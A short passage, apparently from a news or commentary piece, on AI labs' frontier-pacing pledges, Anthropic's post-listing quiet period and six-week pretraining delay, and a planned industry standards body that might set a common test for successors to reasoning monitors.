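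thezvi has urged Anthropic and Google to follow. Anthropic may be unable to for the moment, because it recently listed its shares and securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December. Its filing for the listing states that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". It did delay pretraining its new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with any safety incident. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could be the place to agree on a common test for a successor to reasoning monitors.
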